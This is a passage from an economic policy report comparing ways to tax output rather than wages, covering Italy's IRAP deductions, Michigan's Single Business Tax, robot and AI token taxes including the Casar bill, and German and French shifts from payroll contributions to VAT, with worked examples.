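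Governments responded to complaints with a series of deductions, mostly for labour. In the early years firms could deduct the cost of apprentices and disabled employees, and later that of research staff. From 2005 they could deduct up to €20,000 for each additional permanent employee. In 2007 they gained an allowance of €5,000 for every permanent employee, doubled in the South, and could also deduct all the social contributions they paid for those employees. In 2015 the whole cost of permanent employees became deductible.

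The table shows how this affected the furniture maker and the automated rival from the section on Austria, which has wages of 120 and profit of 300. The figures are based on a rate of 3.9 per cent throughout and on all six of the furniture maker's employees being permanent.

| | Base before deductions | Tax | Base after the 2015 deduction | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture maker, normal year | 540 | 21.1 | 180 | 7.0 |
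| Furniture maker, year with a loss of 60 | 300 | 11.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Automated rival, normal year | 420 | 16.4 | 300 | 11.7 |

After the deduction, the furniture maker's base equals its profit, and the firm pays nothing in a bad year. IRAP still differs from an ordinary profit tax because interest remains in the base. If 40 of the 180 went to a bank as interest, the firm would still be taxed on 180. Pay for temporary staff also remains in the base, so if two of the six employees were on fixed-term contracts at 60 each, the base would be 300.

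IRAP originally charged the furniture maker more than its automated rival, but with the deduction it charges the rival more. If the furniture maker automated and came to resemble the rival, its payment would have fallen from 21.1 to 16.4 under the original tax, but would rise from 7.0 to 11.7 today. The narrower base therefore protects revenue better under automation, provided that the profit stays in Italy, but it raises much less before firms automate. Collecting the original 21.1 from the furniture maker's profit alone would require a rate of 11.7 per cent.

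In *From IRAP to CBIT*, published five years before Italy adopted the deduction, Manzo and Monteduro (2010) compared IRAP with a tax of roughly this kind, which they call a comprehensive business income tax (CBIT). In their model of the economy, IRAP held back activity more than the CBIT did. Using data on more than 150,000 companies, they also found that IRAP was especially hard on small ones.

Taxing.it's *IRAP in Italy* describes years of litigation by self-employed professionals and small businesses. Since 2022, sole traders and individual professionals have been exempt from IRAP.

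IRAP is now a convenient way to tax particular industries. According to *IRAP imprese energetiche 2027* (2026), the budget bill for 2027 would raise the rate for energy firms by 5 percentage points, to more than double the ordinary rate, with further increases in the following two years. Since permanent employees' pay is no longer in these firms' tax base, the increase would be close to a surcharge on profits. Rosti (2026), in *Il governo tassa le banche, ma rischia di tassare la crescita*, puts the yield of a higher corporate tax and tighter IRAP rules at €5.8 billion and warns that penalising profitable banks could damage the economy.

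### What the deductions did for jobs

If taxing wages through IRAP had discouraged hiring, the deductions should have created jobs. Bordignon and colleagues tested this with the 2007 reform. They compared towns up to 100 kilometres either side of the line where the larger southern allowance began, before and after the change. They also compared industries that qualified for the allowance with industries that didn't. In most of their estimates, the larger allowance had no statistically detectable effect on employment. The exception was manufacturing in places where few people commuted across the line, where employment held up 2 to 3.8 percentage points better in the South than in the North.

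The test is weak because the sums were small. For a manual worker on the average wage of €21,000, the reform saved a firm about €420 a year in the North and €630 in the South. Comparing firms across the line therefore measures the effect of an extra €210 or so, about 1 per cent of the wage, during a financial crisis. (Bordignon and colleagues put the total cost of the allowances at €1.5 billion a year, which was about 0.1 per cent of GDP, not the 1 per cent they state.) On 2008 figures, deducting the rest of that worker's pay would save a northern firm another €640, so the 2015 deduction could have had a larger effect than the one this study measured.

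Larger cuts elsewhere have not done much better. Bordignon and colleagues review Nordic studies of regional payroll tax cuts, and none that examined employment found a significant increase, even when Sweden cut the tax by 10 percentage points. Workers received 30 to 60 per cent of the saving as higher wages, and employers apparently kept the rest. Denmark in 1987 and the Austrian plan's supporters both hoped that taking charges off the payroll would create many jobs, and these findings count against that. They also suggest that the health service lost the revenue from IRAP's wage base for little gain in jobs.

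### Michigan's Single Business Tax

The American state of Michigan had already been through much the same process. It adopted its Single Business Tax in 1975, partly to keep revenue stable, and charged 2.35 per cent on the sum of each firm's pay, profit and other components of value added. The tax replaced eight others, including the corporate income tax. Revenue fell by 5 per cent between 1979 and 1982, when the state's car industry was doing very badly, according to figures in the Citizens Research Council of Michigan's *Historic Michigan Single Business Tax Revenue*. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the real fall was more than a quarter. *The Single Business Tax* (Wortley, 2006) describes how, over thirty years, the legislature cut the rate by almost 20 per cent and added so many credits and exemptions that the tax drifted away from value added. Opponents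 then gathered signatures for a repeal, and legislators approved it on 9 August 2006, with effect from the end of 2007. The governor could not veto the repeal because it had begun as a voters' initiative. The law firm Miller Canfield noted that the tax brought in nearly $2 billion a year and that the legislature had not yet agreed on a replacement.

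## Charging the machine: robot taxes and token taxes

A levy on value added taxes what a firm produces, whether people or machines do the work. A robot tax falls only on the machines, and a token tax falls only on the use of AI models, which process text and other data in small units called tokens. Both therefore have a much smaller base. The furniture maker and its automated rival from the section on Austria wear out equipment worth 60 and 180 a year. If they replace it as it wears out, and every machine counts as a robot, a tax on their equipment purchases needs a rate of 50 per cent to raise the 120 that a 10 per cent levy on value added raised. The tax would also give both firms a reason to keep old machines for longer.

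### Gates, the European Parliament and South Korea

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates made the robot tax famous in a February 2017 interview with the news site Quartz. He argued that the government collects income tax and social security contributions when a person does $50,000 of work in a factory, so it should collect a similar amount when a robot does the same work. At 2026 rates, the US federal government collects about $11,500 on a single worker's $50,000 salary: $7,650 in contributions, including the employer's half, and about $3,800 in income tax. Gates wanted to spend the money on jobs such as teaching and care for the elderly. He also thought it reasonable to slow automation a little while people adjusted.

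The European Parliament had rejected a related idea the day before. Mady Delvaux, a Socialist from Luxembourg, had drafted a robotics resolution suggesting that companies might have to report how much robots and AI contributed to their results, so that governments could use the figure for taxes and social contributions. Parliament passed the resolution by 396 votes to 123 but left out the tax.

In August 2017 South Korea announced a cut to an existing tax credit for automation equipment, which newspapers called the world's first robot tax. The credit let companies subtract part of the equipment's cost from their corporate tax bill. For large companies it fell from 3 to 1 per cent, so a machine priced at 100 effectively cost 99 instead of 97. The change was small but easy to administer, because the law already set out which equipment qualified.

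### What counts as a robot

A new tax would need to define what it taxes. An expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* asks, "What counts as one robot?" and sees the same problem with tokens. Under the definition in the European Parliament's resolution, a "smart robot" would need at least a minor physical body and the ability to adapt its behaviour to its surroundings. That would exclude a welding arm that only repeats one movement, because it doesn't adapt, and an AI model that drafts contracts, because it has no body.

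Defining robots by whether they replace workers is no easier. One workshop might buy a computer-controlled saw and dismiss two carpenters, while another buys the same saw to take on orders it used to turn away. To tax only the first workshop, the tax office would have to know how many people each would have employed without the saw.

### Why economists prefer not to tax inputs

Even with a perfect definition, most economists would object that a robot tax changes how firms make things. Suppose a machine can do a job for 40 and a person for 45. A tax of 10 on the machine makes the firm choose the person. The job now uses 5 more of the economy's resources, and the government collects nothing. If the government had taxed the finished product by 10 instead, the firm would still have used the machine and the government would have collected 10.

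Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should tax what people earn and buy but not what firms buy from one another. Economists call this principle production efficiency. Firms buy robots from other firms, so the result seems to rule out taxing robots.

One of the conditions fails in practice, however. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, point out that the government would need separate tax schedules for workers whom robots can replace and workers whom they can't. A tax office can see how much people earn, but not which kind of worker they are. If it helps low earners generously, some high earners may work less to qualify. A robot tax avoids this problem by narrowing the pay gap directly.

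In their model, robots can do only "routine" work. No firm will pay a routine worker more than a robot costs, tax included, so a 30 per cent robot tax raises routine pay by 30 per cent as long as firms still employ both. The table applies the model's equations to an economy where robots cost half what routine workers used to earn, assuming everybody works the same hours throughout.

| | Before automation | Robots, no tax | Robots, 30% tax |
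|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks done by robots | 0% | 75% | 58% |
| Pay of routine workers | 50 | 25 | 32.5 |
| Pay of other workers | 50 | 100 | 76.9 |
| Robot tax revenue | 0 | 0 | 10.3 |
| **Total income** | **100** | **125** | **119.7** |

The tax gives routine workers 7.5 and the government 10.3, but it costs the other workers 23.1, so total income falls by about 4 per cent. It also shrinks the income tax base. Total pay drops from 125 to 109.4, so a 20 per cent tax on pay would raise 3.1 less, a loss of nearly a third of what the robot tax brings in.

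### The rates economists have found

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the best robot tax can be as high as 30 per cent if the government has only a simple income tax like the American one. They don't recommend this, because guaranteeing everyone a minimum income works better. With that guarantee, a robot tax helps only while automation is partial. Once robots do all the routine work, there are no routine wages left to protect, and the tax only makes production more expensive. The displaced workers live on transfers and are still better off than under the current tax system.

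This undercuts Gates's reasoning about lost revenue. Under full automation the government collects nothing from routine workers, but the best robot tax in the model is still zero because other workers earn more and can pay instead. In the version Guerreiro and his co-authors published in 2022, the tax is also temporary, falling to zero once the workers who were too far into their careers to change occupation have retired.

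In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning (2023) find a much lower rate, between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's price. Their estimate draws on evidence of how industrial robots have affected American wages at different income levels. It also assumes that the government has a more flexible income tax, which reduces the need for a robot tax. They also show that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality grows.

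Both estimates concern machines that compete with low-paid workers, but AI may compete with well-paid ones, which can reverse the conclusion. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, model an economy with ordinary machines, AI, manual workers and cognitive workers, for whom AI is the closer substitute. As long as cognitive workers earn more than manual workers, AI narrows the pay gap between them, so the government should subsidise AI and tax ordinary machines. Taxing AI becomes optimal when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. A basic income doesn't change either result.

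The paper's description of the turning point is a little loose, because nobody in the model can change type. The turning point depends on which group would gain by earning less and claiming the other's benefits. At first, cognitive workers would gain by doing this. If AI pushes their pay below that of manual workers, manual workers would gain instead, and more AI then widens the pay gap.

RAND expects AI to hit lawyers, analysts and financial professionals hardest. By this logic, that is a reason not to tax AI yet, as long as those people still earn more than carpenters. The reason doesn't apply to lawyers who can't find work, since they already earn less than carpenters. The model also shows only whether to tax or subsidise AI, not by how much.

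### Whether American tax law already favours machines

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the US taxes labour more heavily than machines, whereas the argument against taxing machines assumes that the tax system treats the two alike to begin with. They put the effective tax rate on labour between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent, and the rate on equipment and software at about 5 per cent after the 2017 tax cuts. The gap exists partly because firms can deduct equipment faster than it wears out. As a result, some firms automate jobs that a person could do at a lower cost before tax.

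Their main remedy is to tax labour less and capital more, which they estimate would raise employment by about 4 per cent. A special tax on automation is useful only if the government can't correct those rates. It would then apply to tasks where machines are barely better than people, since automating those tasks adds little to output.

Gates made a similar point in August 2026, when he called for a tax on tokens as well as robots. He said the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (quoted in Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The labour-law blog OnLabor explains that firms can write off AI as a business expense but must pay payroll taxes on employees. Firms can write off wages too, so for AI rented by the token, the main difference is the payroll tax. A government could remove that difference by cutting payroll taxes instead of taxing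 AI.

### Raising money or slowing automation

Gates wanted a robot tax both to raise money and to slow automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, show why one tax may not do both. In their model, workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its staff takes sales away from its rivals. Applying their illustrative figures to a $50,000 job in an industry of seven firms, the argument runs as follows:

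1. AI does the job for $15,000 a year, which saves the firm $35,000.
2. The displaced worker recovers 30 per cent of the lost pay elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining $35,000 on the industry's products. The industry loses $17,500 in sales.
3. The seven firms share that loss equally. The firm that automated bears $2,500 and its rivals bear $15,000.
4. Some jobs are harder to automate than others. The cost of fitting AI into the business rises from nothing for the easiest job to $50,000 for the hardest.
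5. The firm keeps automating until that cost reaches $32,500, which happens at 65 per cent of its jobs. All seven firms would earn more if each of them stopped at 35 per cent, but no firm gains by stopping alone.

A profit tax doesn't change this decision. At a rate of 30 per cent, the firm keeps 70 per cent of what it saves and bears 70 per cent of what it spends. A job that was worth automating before the tax is still worth automating, and the firm still stops at 65 per cent. In the model, the firm maximises (1 − t) × profit instead of profit, and 1 − t cancels out.

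A charge of $15,000 for each automated job changes the firm's decision because it makes the firm pay for the sales its rivals lose. The firm now automates 35 per cent of its jobs instead of 65 per cent. If it has 100 jobs, the charge raises $525,000. A government that expected the firm to keep automating 65 jobs would have budgeted for $975,000. A charge of $32,500 would stop automation altogether and raise nothing.

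A government that mainly needs money should therefore prefer the profit tax, because firms go on automating and earning profits under it. If its main aim is to keep people in work, it needs a charge on each job automated, though this raises less money the more jobs it saves.

The result for profit taxes holds only if firms can deduct the full cost of automating immediately. They can do this with tokens, which are an ordinary running cost. If a firm has to deduct a machine's price over many years, a profit tax discourages it from buying the machine.

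The case for a charge as high as $15,000 is weaker. In the basic version of the model, firms produce as much after automating as before, and prices fall because customers have less to spend. The model counts the lower prices as a loss to firms but not as a gain to buyers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge, in an extension where AI also raises output, that their measure understates real gains in consumption. The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, and the problem shrinks if they do. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, the same reasoning would support a subsidy.

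The charge would also be harder to collect than a profit tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, purchase records and compulsory reporting to find out how many jobs each firm has automated.

### OpenAI's suggestions

In April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page policy paper that warned of a shrinking tax base for programmes such as Social Security. It proposed higher taxes on capital gains "at the top" and on corporate income, or "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns". *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess* (Angelo, 2026) reports that it also mentioned "taxes related to automated labor". Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) notes that the proposals would reverse American tax policy, since Congress has kept taxes on capital low to encourage investment. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the ideas as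 "early and exploratory".

The taxes the paper spells out would cost OpenAI little at present. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *34 Ways to Tax AI* that OpenAI and Anthropic pay no federal corporate income tax because they don't make a profit. A higher rate would not affect them until they made a profit, whereas a tax on tokens would apply from the first sale.

### The Casar bill

Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced such a tax on 6 August 2026. The bill went to two House committees, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), and has not had a vote. Casar writes in The American Prospect that the tax is meant to slow job losses and fund a jobs programme.

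Each year, companies that develop, modify or sell access to large AI models would pay whichever of two amounts is higher:

- 2 per cent of the market value of the tokens they process
- 3 per cent of their revenue from AI services, including some dealings with related companies

Those rates apply when unemployment is 5 per cent or less, and they rise with unemployment above that level. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a policy-tracking service, the bill uses the U-4 measure of unemployment, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count.

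In an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar says the double test keeps a company from cutting its tax by changing what it calls a token. For a company that sells all its tokens at market value, 3 per cent of revenue is always the higher amount. The token test sets the tax only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. If free services count at market value, a company that sells AI services for 100 and gives away another 80 worth owes 3.6 instead of 3.

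Some models are free to download, so there is no seller to tax. The company using the model would pay instead, but only if it used the model to reduce its labour costs, according to Casar's announcement, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). This raises the same problem as the two workshops with the same saw.

All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and non-profits to create jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care. The jobs would have to be full-time and come with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money could go to training.

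At the starting rate of 3 per cent, every $100 billion of AI revenue would bring in $3 billion. If each job costs $60,000 a year with benefits, that pays for 50,000 jobs. In Dynan and colleagues' scenario with modest job losses, AI puts 3 million people out of work. Employing them all would cost $180 billion a year, which would require $6 trillion of AI revenue at the starting rate. A programme on that scale would therefore need much higher rates.

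Unemployment is also an imprecise trigger. It rises in any recession, so a banking crisis could raise the tax on AI. A lawyer who loses a job to AI and ends up driving a delivery van isn't unemployed, so the tax wouldn't rise even though the government had lost most of the lawyer's income tax.

The starting rate is very low if the aim is to slow job losses. The table compares it with the other charges in this section, for AI that costs $15,000 a year and does a $50,000 job. The percentages from the robot studies apply to the price of robots, so they are only a rough guide for AI.

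| | Share of AI cost | Charge per year |
|---|---|---|
| Casar bill, starting rate on revenue | 3% | $450 |
| Costinot and Werning | 1–3.7% | $150–$555 |
| Guerreiro and colleagues, highest rate | 30% | $4,500 |
| Gates, matching the worker's taxes | 77% | $11,500 |
| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | 100% | $15,000 |

No firm would give up a saving of $35,000 to avoid a tax of $450. The revenue would also shrink as AI became cheaper. If competition cut the cost of doing the job to $1,500, the tax would fall to $45, although the worker would still be unemployed.

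### How a token tax piles up

A tax on AI sales that applies to sales between businesses has the same defect as the turnover tax in the first section. Suppose a government charges 10 per cent on every sale of AI services. A developer sells access to its model to a legal research service, which sells answers to a company that makes an AI assistant for households. Each company adds its own work and passes the tax on in full.

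| Seller | Cost of supplies | Own work | Tax at 10% | Price with tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | 0 | 100 | 10 | 110 |
| Legal research service | 110 | 60 | 17 | 187 |
| Household assistant | 187 | 90 | 27.7 | 304.7 |

The household would pay 250 without the tax. The government collects 54.7, about 22 per cent of that, because it taxes the developer's work three times and also charges tax on the tax already included in the price. A single company that did all three jobs would owe 25. The tax therefore favours large AI companies over the small ones that build on their models.

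Korinek and Lockwood would charge only the final sale to a consumer, which raises 25 in both cases. In TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: How to Tax AI*, Lockwood says the government should tax somebody who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter but not somebody who uses it to build an advertising campaign. Firms could then use as much AI as made business sense, and the government could tax the resulting profits. PRIA's summary of the Casar bill mentions exclusions for some research and non-profit uses, but none for business customers.

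A token tax charged only on final use doesn't pile up through the stages of production, but it exempts nearly all the AI that replaces workers. A teenager using a chatbot would pay the tax, but a law firm that replaced its junior lawyers with AI would pay nothing because it is a business user. Korinek and Lockwood accept this because they would collect the money from the law firm's clients through a general consumption tax. The token tax is a small part of that consumption tax and does nothing to slow automation.

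Casar answers the efficiency objection by arguing that AI use grows along with unemployment, whereas a company's profits may have nothing to do with AI. But AI use and unemployment are less closely linked than this suggests, since hospitals and schools that use AI without dismissing anybody would buy tokens too. A better argument for taxing sales is that AI companies have large sales and no profits to tax.

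### Thirty-four options and what they are for

Ramzanali, who works at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator and supports the Casar bill, published his list of options in October 2026. Brookings released a survey by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur in the same month, *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026). Ramzanali doesn't recommend a particular tax but sorts the possibilities by what they fall on:

| What the tax falls on | Options | Who sends the money | Examples |
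|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 10 | Operators, owners, investors, cloud providers | Electricity tax, water fee |
| Chips | 2 | Data centre operators, importers, exporters | Tariff on AI chips |
| Data | 3 | AI developers, platforms, data brokers | Tax on data brokers |
| AI companies and products | 10 | AI companies and business users | Token tax, robotaxi tax |
| Automation | 4 | Employers | Robot tax, layoff tax |
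| General tax reform | 5 | Businesses, investors, wealthy people, heirs | VAT, higher corporate tax |

The advantage of a layoff tax over a robot tax is that dismissals are easy to identify. But it makes hiring riskier for employers, and a company that runs on AI from the start pays nothing because it never dismisses anyone.

Gordon and Patel complain that people began debating which tax to use before settling what lawmakers were trying to achieve. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a research group in Washington, distinguishes three aims: spreading the gains more fairly, addressing particular harms, and giving the public a stake in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal for a one-time 50 per cent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI serves the third aim, because it would put half of the companies' shares in a public fund.

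*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists harms of AI that include pressure on the local environment, lost jobs and risks from rapid development of the most advanced AI. A token tax addresses these harms poorly because the same number of tokens can help a nurse or replace a clerk. A water fee would address a data centre's water use more directly.

### ITIF's objections and the replies

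*The Case Against Taxing Robots*, published by the think tank ITIF in 2019, argued that robot taxes would slow productivity growth and therefore wage growth, and that displaced workers would find other jobs. ITIF's June 2026 column extends the innovation argument to AI taxes. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* adds that taxing computing power would make the United States less competitive. Muresianu, in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, warns against designing taxes for "outlandish" scenarios and would rather shift taxation towards consumption and reform unemployment insurance.

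The strength of ITIF's objection about innovation depends on the tax rate. If the price of AI for a given task halves every year, a 3 per cent tax would make buyers wait about 16 days longer for any given price. That delay would hardly threaten progress, but it wouldn't help workers either. A 100 per cent tax would make buyers wait a year longer, and at that rate the objection is strong. The objection about competitiveness applies mainly to taxes on chips and data centres, which companies can build abroad. A charge on sales to American customers could cover foreign models too.

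Acemoglu and his co-authors respond that slowing automation makes the economy more productive when the tax system pushes firms to automate jobs that people could do at a lower cost. That argument doesn't apply to AI that does a $50,000 job for $15,000.

Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University quoted in Casar's announcement, argues that the tax would raise little if the predictions of mass unemployment proved wrong. In that case, it would also do little damage. Xavier Oberson, a professor of tax law in Geneva, told Transformer that governments should study AI taxes now because international agreement would take years.

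The deeper disagreement is about whether machines and workers complement each other. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that taxing capital stops hurting workers once advanced robots and AI can operate without them. According to a New York Times article excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, replied that the usual view that taxing capital hurts workers holds until robots have completely taken over, because such taxes deprive workers of tools that raise their pay.

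Korinek and Lockwood agree with Albrecht about the present but describe a later stage in which AI systems run companies on their own and reinvest almost everything they earn. Such companies would report little profit, and people would consume little of what they made, so taxes on profit and consumption would raise little from them. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax the resources that the AI systems accumulate, at a rate that depends on how willing people are to postpone consumption.

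## Moving the charge to consumption: VAT in place of contributions

A government that wants to tax output instead of wages may be able to use an existing tax, by raising VAT and spending the money on cuts to payroll contributions. VAT falls on what residents buy, wherever the seller books its profit. Economists call the switch from contributions to VAT a fiscal devaluation because it helps exporters much as a weaker currency would. Exporters' labour costs fall, while imports bear the higher VAT.

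### Germany in 2007

On 1 January 2007 Germany raised its standard VAT rate from 16 to 19 per cent and cut unemployment insurance contributions from 6.5 to 4.2 per cent of wages. Only about one of the three extra points of VAT went towards the cut, according to the Bundesbank's *Price and volume effects of VAT increase on 1 January 2007* (2008). Most of the rest helped to balance the budget. VAT and the tax on insurance premiums, which also rose by three points, together raised €24.5 billion (16 per cent) more than in 2006.

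Many workers lost more from the VAT rise than they gained from the contribution cut. Sultan (2020), in *Who Carries the Burden of the Value-Added Tax?*, estimates that the cut gave a single person on the average West German income about €16 a month, after income tax and increases in other contributions. If shops passed on the whole VAT rise, consumer prices went up by about 1.4 per cent, so anyone who gained €16 but spent more than €1,150 a month was worse off. Pensioners paid the higher VAT and gained nothing directly from the cut.

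Economists disagree about how much of the tax increase shops passed on. The Bundesbank compared the prices of 40 goods and services with their earlier trends. By the end of 2007, prices had risen 2.6 percentage points more than expected, which matches the full tax increase. Individual businesses varied widely around that average. A third of the men's hairdressers in the sample never raised their prices, while the most common price rise among the others was almost twice the tax increase.

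Danninger and Carare (2008), in *Inflation Smoothing and the Modest Effect of VAT in Germany*, estimated the share passed on at 73 per cent. They compared goods taxed at the standard rate with goods taxed at the reduced rate, which are mostly food. Sultan objects that food prices soared worldwide at the time. If so, the comparison made the effect of the tax look smaller than it was.

Sultan used French prices as the comparison instead and found an average effect too small to distinguish from zero, possibly because firms used their savings on contributions to hold prices down. Prices responded more in 1998, when VAT rose by one percentage point without a cut in contributions, although that effect was also statistically uncertain.

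The savings were too small to explain much of the difference. Employers paid half the contribution, so the furniture maker from the first section would have saved 1.15 per cent of its wage bill of 360, or about 4. Its domestic customers would have paid 24 more in VAT. A comparison with France also includes the effect of anything else that slowed German price growth, such as weak wage growth. Customers probably paid most of the tax, but the evidence is weaker than the Bundesbank's average suggests.

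Because Germany announced the VAT rise more than a year ahead, people also bought early. Private car registrations were about 25 per cent higher in the last quarter of 2006 than in the previous quarter. The Bundesbank estimates that the rise then reduced household consumption growth in 2007 by about 1.25 percentage points, though the economy still grew faster than its long-run trend.

### Small gains in jobs

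Gadatsch, Stähler and Weigert (2015), in *German labor market and fiscal reforms 1999 to 2008*, simulated a decade of German reforms and found that together they raised GDP by about 2 per cent and lowered the unemployment rate by 1.8 percentage points by 2015. The Hartz reforms, which changed unemployment benefits and job centres, accounted for most of these gains, followed by income tax cuts. Shifts from contributions to consumption taxes, made in 2007 and through an earlier series of fuel and energy tax rises, came third. Gadatsch and colleagues conclude that governments should not expect much from such shifts.

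A larger shift would probably do more, but not in proportion to its size. In *Shifting Taxes from Labor to Consumption*, Pestel and Sommer (2015) simulated a further rise in German VAT from 19 to 25 per cent, which would raise €29 billion, and compared two ways of returning the money. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. Before the reform, it is 0.303.

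| | Cut contributions by 15.5% | Cut income tax by 16.9% |
|---|---|---|
| More people willing to work | 124,000 | 86,000 |
| Change in inequality | +0.001 | +0.013 |

Total hours rise by the equivalent of 200,000 to 250,000 full-time jobs in both cases, or about 0.5 per cent of employment. Swapping contributions for VAT barely changes inequality because contributions are already hard on low earners, as they apply even to low wages but not to earnings above a ceiling. Pensioners still lose about 2 per cent of their income because they pay VAT but no longer earn wages.

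The job figures depend on the assumptions that workers receive the whole saving and that everyone who wants a job finds one. If employers keep three quarters or more of the saving, the hours people want to work fall instead. The second assumption is a poor one for an economy in which machines are replacing workers. A cut would have to lead firms to hire in such an economy, and the Italian and Nordic evidence on cheaper labour gives little reason to expect that.

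### France and Denmark

In France, Nicolas Sarkozy's government planned to use the whole VAT rise to make labour cheaper. Early in 2012 parliament voted to raise VAT from 19.6 to 21.2 per cent that October and to cut employers' family contributions by about €13 billion. A higher charge on income from capital was to cover the rest of the cost. Supporters and opponents both called it the *TVA sociale*, or social VAT. François Hollande won the presidency in May, and the new majority repealed the VAT rise that summer, before it took effect.

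The French plan was a purer swap of VAT for contributions than the German one, but it was politically weaker. Germany's two largest parties agreed on the VAT rise just after an election, so neither could campaign against it. Sarkozy's supporters had to defend higher prices weeks before an election, while the savings went to employers first. France later raised VAT to 20 per cent in 2014, alongside a tax credit for employers based on their wage bills, and Sultan counts the combination as a fiscal devaluation.

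Denmark completed its own switch in 1992, when it replaced its short-lived levy on value added with a higher VAT. Its 25 per cent VAT has an unusually broad base, because Denmark is the only EU country in Pestel and Sommer's survey without a reduced rate.

### A tax on wages and on existing wealth

A VAT and a wage tax are more alike than they look. Korinek and Lockwood build their case for consumption taxes on this similarity, which a rate of 25 per cent illustrates:

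1. A worker earns 100 and spends it all. With VAT, the 100 buys goods worth 80 before tax. A 20 per cent tax on wages would also leave the worker with 80.
2. A retired shop owner has savings of 1,000. With VAT, they buy goods worth 800. A one-time tax of 20 per cent on the savings would also leave 800.
3. A constant VAT at rate t is therefore equivalent to a tax of t ÷ (1 + t) on wages, plus a one-time tax at the same rate on wealth that people hold when the VAT begins. The one-time tax brings in money sooner, so the government would have to save some of it to match the VAT.
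4. The reward for saving stays the same. If savings earn 5 per cent, waiting a year lets the shop owner buy 840 instead of 800, which is 5 per cent more. A 20 per cent tax on the interest would cut that reward to 4 per cent.

The last step works only if the rate stays constant. When people expect it to rise, they have a reason to buy early, as German car buyers did in 2006.

The one-time tax on wealth is the main difference between VAT and a wage tax, and it explains why pensioners lose from the switch. Many paid tax on their wages, saved part of what was left, and would pay tax again when they spent it. An open levy on savings would look like confiscation, and people would fear another one. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that an unexpected rise in VAT implicitly taxes savings in the same way.

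VAT also discourages work. The worker in the example gets 80 worth of goods for 100 worth of work under either tax. Replacing contributions with VAT helps only because owners and pensioners pay part of the tax, which allows a lower rate for everyone. This fits the small gains in the German simulations.

### What rate would replace the other taxes

American taxes at all levels of government come to about 25 per cent of GDP. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax would need a rate of roughly 37.5 per cent to replace them all, because consumption is about two thirds of income and 0.25 ÷ ⅔ = 0.375. Shops would add this to the pre-tax price, so the tax would make up 27 per cent of what customers paid. A flat tax on personal income would need a rate of about 31 per cent to raise the same revenue.

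In practice, VAT covers much less than all consumption. In Germany, about 54 per cent of household spending is taxed at the standard rate, according to Pestel and Sommer. An American tax that covered only that share would need a rate of 69 per cent.

Germany's latest debate shows how exemptions use up the money. In March 2026 the governing coalition considered raising VAT from 19 to 21 per cent to pay for cuts in taxes on labour. Mengden, in *Shifting Germany's Tax Burden from Labor to Consumption*, estimates the effect of various changes:

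| Change | Extra revenue per year |
|---|---|
| Standard rate from 19% to 21% | €14.5 billion |
| The same, with the reduced rate cut from 7% to 4% | about €3 billion |
| The same, with no VAT on food | none |
| Reduced rate raised to 19%, standard rate unchanged | up to €40 billion |

The reduced VAT rate is meant to protect poorer households, but it does so badly. Pestel and Sommer found that raising both German rates had almost the same effect on the distribution of income as raising only the standard one, because rich and poor households spend similar shares of their budgets on goods taxed at the reduced rate.

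Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo economic research institute, proposed a single VAT rate of 19 per cent in August 2026, with a credit for poorer households. Politicians in both governing parties rejected it, according to n-tv's *Union und SPD gegen einheitliche Mehrwertsteuer von 19 Prozent* (2026). Truger (2026), in *Eine Mehrwertsteuererhöhung ist und bleibt ungerecht*, argues that any VAT rise would make the tax system less fair. Whether that is true depends largely on how the government uses the revenue.

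### A flat VAT paid back in cash

Suppose a country has five equally common kinds of household. It charges VAT of 20 per cent on everything households buy and divides the revenue equally among them. The amounts are in thousands of dollars a year, and everyone buys the same goods as before.

| Household | Income before grant | Spending before VAT | VAT | Grant | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
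| Without a job | 12 | 10 | 2 | 12 | +10 |
| Pensioner | 24 | 20 | 4 | 12 | +8 |
| Clerk | 54 | 40 | 8 | 12 | +4 |
| Engineer | 120 | 80 | 16 | 12 | −4 |
| Owner | 400 | 150 | 30 | 12 | −18 |

VAT alone takes 17 per cent of the jobless household's income and 7.5 per cent of the owner's, because the owner saves a larger share of income. With the grant, a household gains if it spends less than the average of 60.

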